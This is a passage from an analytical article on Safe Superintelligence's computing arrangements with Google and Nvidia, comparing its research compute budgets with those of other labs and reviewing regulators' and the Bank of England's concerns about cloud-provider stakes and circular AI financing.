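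That forecast now looks wrong, since Google released Gemini 4 in October and it is one of the strongest public models. The complaint about long contracts doesn't depend on the forecast, though, and Google does seem to be short of computing. In June it limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not supply enough capacity, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Four months earlier, Google had reportedly agreed to rent Meta billions of dollars' worth of chips.

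Google's executives have defended the policy. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said that selling to Anthropic is a natural result of Google being a "platform company", according to Kan and colleagues. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in an October interview that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on computing, even when this limits cloud sales in the short term. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* also reports that he said Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so it can't quickly add enough capacity to end a shortage.

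Pichai's answer only partly addresses the objection. Google presumably can't give DeepMind first claim to chips it has already sold or promised to others, and Anthropic's contract runs until 2033. But Google can decide how much to promise next, and *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that it was still keeping most of its TPUs in July 2026. SSI must have accounted for very little of the computing DeepMind lost to outside customers.

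Customers also take a risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first, or favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". SSI would be one of those competitors if Alphabet owns a stake in it. Anthropic also said that suppliers could use what they learned about its operations to compete with it. It has tried to limit its dependence by using several makes of chip and arranging its own data centres.

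### Regulators and the Bank of England

Competition officials had raised similar concerns before the SSI agreement. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into cloud companies' investments in AI labs. In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could restrict other companies' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, and give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

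Anthropic's contract with Google illustrates the second concern. If Anthropic moved all its work to another cloud, it would still owe Google the unspent part of $121.3 billion. Khan told the news site Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the conflicts were hard to foresee or mitigate. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which limits its formal control but not its power as a supplier.

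After a judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, the US Justice Department proposed making the company sell its stakes in AI firms, including Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025, a month before Reuters reported Alphabet's investment in Safe Superintelligence. DatacenterDynamics noted that Google might still have to report its AI investments to the department. Google kept its Anthropic shares and bought more.

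In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system and that the financing was becoming more circular, Reuters reported. Anthropic's TPU leases show how circular financing can work. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in loan notes instead of cash, Rijo found. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Broadcom could lose both a tenant and the money it had lent for the rent, while Google would have a weaker customer and less valuable shares.

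Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, uses a case study of Anthropic to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier computing. This is compatible with the Bank's warning, since money can be easy to raise shortly before it becomes hard to repay. Anthropic can pay for now, as it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, before counting the proceeds of its share sale, and owed $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year from 30 September 2026. But its computing and infrastructure bill rose by 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by 47%.

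## SSI's computing from the TPU agreement to the Nvidia agreement

By early July 2025, SSI had turned down a takeover bid from Meta and lost Daniel Gross, its chief executive and the co-founder who managed its computing. *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC, that Meta made the bid earlier that year and also tried to hire Sutskever, who refused both offers. Meta then hired Gross. *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes this as Meta's second choice after the failed bid.

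In a message to staff and investors that SSI posted on 3 July, Sutskever said that Gross had left on 29 June, that he himself was now chief executive and that Daniel Levy was president (SSI, *Updates*, 2025). "We have the compute," he wrote, adding that SSI also had the team and knew what to do. He didn't name a supplier, but if Reuters' sources were right about SSI's hardware, he mostly meant Google's chips. Sutskever had just lost a co-founder and had reason to reassure investors, so his remark is only modest evidence that the TPU agreement had given SSI enough computing.

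### The case for a lab without customers

Sutskever defended the claim at length in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked how SSI, with less compute than other frontier labs, could tell which of its ideas was the next transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Sutskever replied that SSI had more compute for research than people assumed. It had raised $3 billion. Its rivals had raised far more, but much of their money was earmarked for inference to serve customers. A lab with products also needs salespeople and engineers, and some of its researchers have to work on product features. He said that after these expenses, the difference in what is left for research "becomes a lot smaller".

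He also argued that a lab doesn't need the largest possible computer to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, used two GPUs. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's.

The first argument can be checked against published budgets. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, and later did the same for Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, in 2025.

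| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese labs come from their stock-market filings. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports and are partly projections, and OpenAI's exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even so, all four companies spent more on developing models than on serving them. Sutskever may have been thinking of the large data-centre contracts that labs were signing for later years, which these figures don't cover.

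OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, are even less favourable to Sutskever's case. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, while its cost of revenue, probably largely inference, was $7.5 billion. The research figure includes salaries, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing.

If SSI spread its $3 billion evenly over three years and spent all of it on compute, it would spend $1 billion a year. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were about $34 billion, 34 times as much, while its research payments to Microsoft were about 11 times as much. Sutskever was therefore right that the gap shrinks when only research is counted, but it is still large. These assumptions also favor SSI, because it had to pay its staff as well as buy compute.

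Patel made a similar objection, citing public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the bigger labs divide their compute among many projects and types of data. Little of that compute seems to go to the final training of released models, which Epoch AI estimates used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

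The reply makes more sense when compute is measured per person. SSI had about 20 employees in April 2025, so $1 billion a year would have given each one $50 million of compute. At that rate, OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 would have been enough for 100 people. An SSI researcher could probably run larger experiments than most OpenAI researchers, although OpenAI could run far more experiments in total.

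Sutskever's historical examples are weaker evidence, because he chose ideas that later succeeded. Many other ideas presumably looked good on a few GPUs and then failed on thousands. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only as people confirmed it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that much more compute helps a lab build the best possible system. He claimed only that SSI had enough compute to prove its approach was correct. Outsiders couldn't check this claim, because SSI had published no research.

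### What $1 billion a year could rent

Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending uses a typical rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100. At that price, renting one chip continuously for a year costs $17,520, so $1 billion rents about 57,000 chips for a year. At Epoch AI's low and high prices of $1.50 and $3, it rents about 76,000 and 38,000 chips, respectively.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of SSI's contract. The price is for GPUs, but SSI mostly rented TPUs, and nobody outside the two companies knows what Google charged or how much SSI spent.

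Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. A lab that spent $1 billion a year could therefore have rented a cluster in about that range all year. This supports Sutskever's statement to Patel that SSI's compute was "really not that small", but the rent would have used a third of SSI's money in a year.

### The Nvidia agreement of July 2026

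On 27 July 2026, eight months after the interview, SSI announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia, which would invest in the lab and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. In a joint release published by Nvidia, the companies called the investment "substantial" and said they expected SSI's compute to grow by an order of magnitude. SSI said on X that it would have ten times its existing compute within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

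Neither company disclosed the sum, but one person briefed on the deal told Reuters that Nvidia was buying $5 billion of equity (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). Bloomberg had reported the amount earlier. Two people told Reuters that the deal came together within weeks, so SSI may not have been planning it when Sutskever spoke to Patel.

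The Nvidia agreement is consistent with his earlier claim that SSI had enough compute to test its ideas, since SSI now said that its research had reached the point of being "worth scaling". If that is true, the compute it had before the deal, most of it apparently on TPUs, was enough for the first stage. Nvidia is the only outsider known to have examined the research before backing this judgment, and it earns money when labs scale up.

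A tenfold rise is hard to interpret without a starting point. If SSI had been spending $1 billion a year, ten times the computing at the same price would cost $10 billion a year, twice Nvidia's reported investment. SSI was therefore probably spending much less than $1 billion, or expects far more computing per dollar from Vera Rubin, or both. The companies also didn't say how they measured computing, so part of the increase could come from a switch to a shorter number format, such as FP8.

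SSI would still be well behind the largest labs in computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI.

Reported totals for SSI's funding differ. Sutskever's figure of $3 billion in November 2025 matches the $1 billion round of 2024 plus $2 billion in April 2025, so PYMNTS's figure of $6 billion for the second round looks like an error. CTech had already put the total at over $3 billion in July 2025. The Decoder gave about $2 billion a year later, which seems to leave out one of the rounds. SiliconANGLE, citing PitchBook, gave more than $7 billion, which may include Nvidia's money, though the article is unclear on this. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also gives $7 billion. Adding Nvidia's reported $5 billion to Sutskever's $3 billion gives $8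 billion, which is probably the best estimate, though the $5 billion figure comes from an anonymous source.

### Is SSI leaving Google's chips?

SSI had mainly relied on Google's chips, according to the Wall Street Journal, and The Decoder's headline described the Nvidia deal as moving SSI away from them. 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* makes the same claim and describes Nvidia as having won a customer from Google. It gives the same funding total and valuation as The Decoder and the same remark by Sutskever about the human brain, so both articles probably drew on the Journal, and it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

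The companies did not mention Google or TPUs in the release. If all the growth in SSI's compute comes from Nvidia, TPUs would go from being its main hardware to providing only a tenth of its compute, even if SSI kept all its TPUs.

Google might keep SSI as a cloud customer even if it no longer supplies the chips. The companies didn't say who would host the new systems, and Google Cloud rents Vera Rubin GPUs to customers including Ineffable Intelligence. SSI could also use another cloud provider or its own data centre.

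There is also no evidence that Alphabet has sold its reported stake. The release's partial list of investors leaves out Alphabet, but it also leaves out NFDG and SV Angel, which SSI had listed as backers in 2024. Globes still named Alphabet as an investor a month later.

### How the two agreements compare

The Nvidia agreement is much better documented than the TPU agreement. In 2025 Google described the TPU agreement in one sentence, and Reuters could not learn the terms of either investment. In 2026 Nvidia and SSI confirmed both the investment and the supply of chips, and both chief executives commented. The price of the computing and the number of chips are still secret. As with the Google agreement, neither side mentioned any safety conditions.

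According to the release, Nvidia invested after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Google is not known to have received such access. SSI had reportedly told even its backers little in April 2025, although Alphabet may have had an unreported private briefing.

Such access carries a risk for SSI, because Nvidia supplies most of its competitors and has invested in some of them. Nvidia made a similar deal with Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026. Nvidia would damage its business if it passed one customer's secrets to another, but it could still learn from SSI's work which kinds of computing will matter and design chips accordingly.

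SSI and Nvidia said they would work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". Google announced no such work with SSI on TPUs. Chips take years to design, so Nvidia would benefit from early knowledge of an unusual training method, and SSI might get hardware that runs its method well. Nvidia will presumably sell the same hardware to everyone else, though, so SSI's advantage might not last long. It will also be harder for SSI to go back to TPUs as its methods and Nvidia's chips become more closely matched.

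### Commercial pressure from a supplier

SSI has no customers, which removes one source of the commercial pressure its founders promised to avoid but makes the lab more dependent on whoever pays for its computers. If the reported figures are right, Nvidia has provided about five-eighths of the money SSI has raised.

A $5 billion investment doesn't necessarily give Nvidia control of SSI. If Nvidia bought its shares at SSI's last known valuation of $32 billion, before the new money, it would own about 13.5% of the company. Its stake would be smaller at a higher valuation, which is quite likely after 15 months of rising AI valuations. Nobody has reported that Nvidia received voting rights or a board seat.

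Nvidia may also suit a lab with no product better than a venture capital firm would, because it earns money as soon as SSI buys its hardware, whether or not SSI has any customers. A venture capital firm eventually needs to sell its shares at a profit. Google is a more awkward supplier, because Google DeepMind competes with SSI and needs the same TPUs. Adding Nvidia made SSI less dependent on a competitor. SSI could also use each supplier's offer to negotiate better terms with the other, provided it keeps its code working on both kinds of chip. That is a burden for a company with just over 50 employees, by Globes' count.

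The cost of the larger computer is a more serious threat to SSI's independence. Sutskever told Patel that AI that could learn as well as people and then surpass them was about 5 to 20 years away. Even if SSI still had all $8 billion at the end of 2026, it could spend only about $2 billion a year to make the money last until late 2030, the early end of that range. Ten times its old compute could easily cost more than that. SSI would then have to cut back, start selling something or raise more money, and Nvidia would be an obvious source. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself".

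Globes wrote in August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but it gave no source. An early release wouldn't prove that the pressure had worked, because Sutskever had already told Patel that SSI might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence, either because the work could take too long or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually.

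### No model so far

SSI had not released a product or published any research when Nvidia invested, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. A few days later, Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model in August, as reported in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Globes lists Atreides among SSI's investors, so Baker may have known the company's schedule, but he also had a financial reason to raise expectations. There was no public sign of a release by early December 2026.
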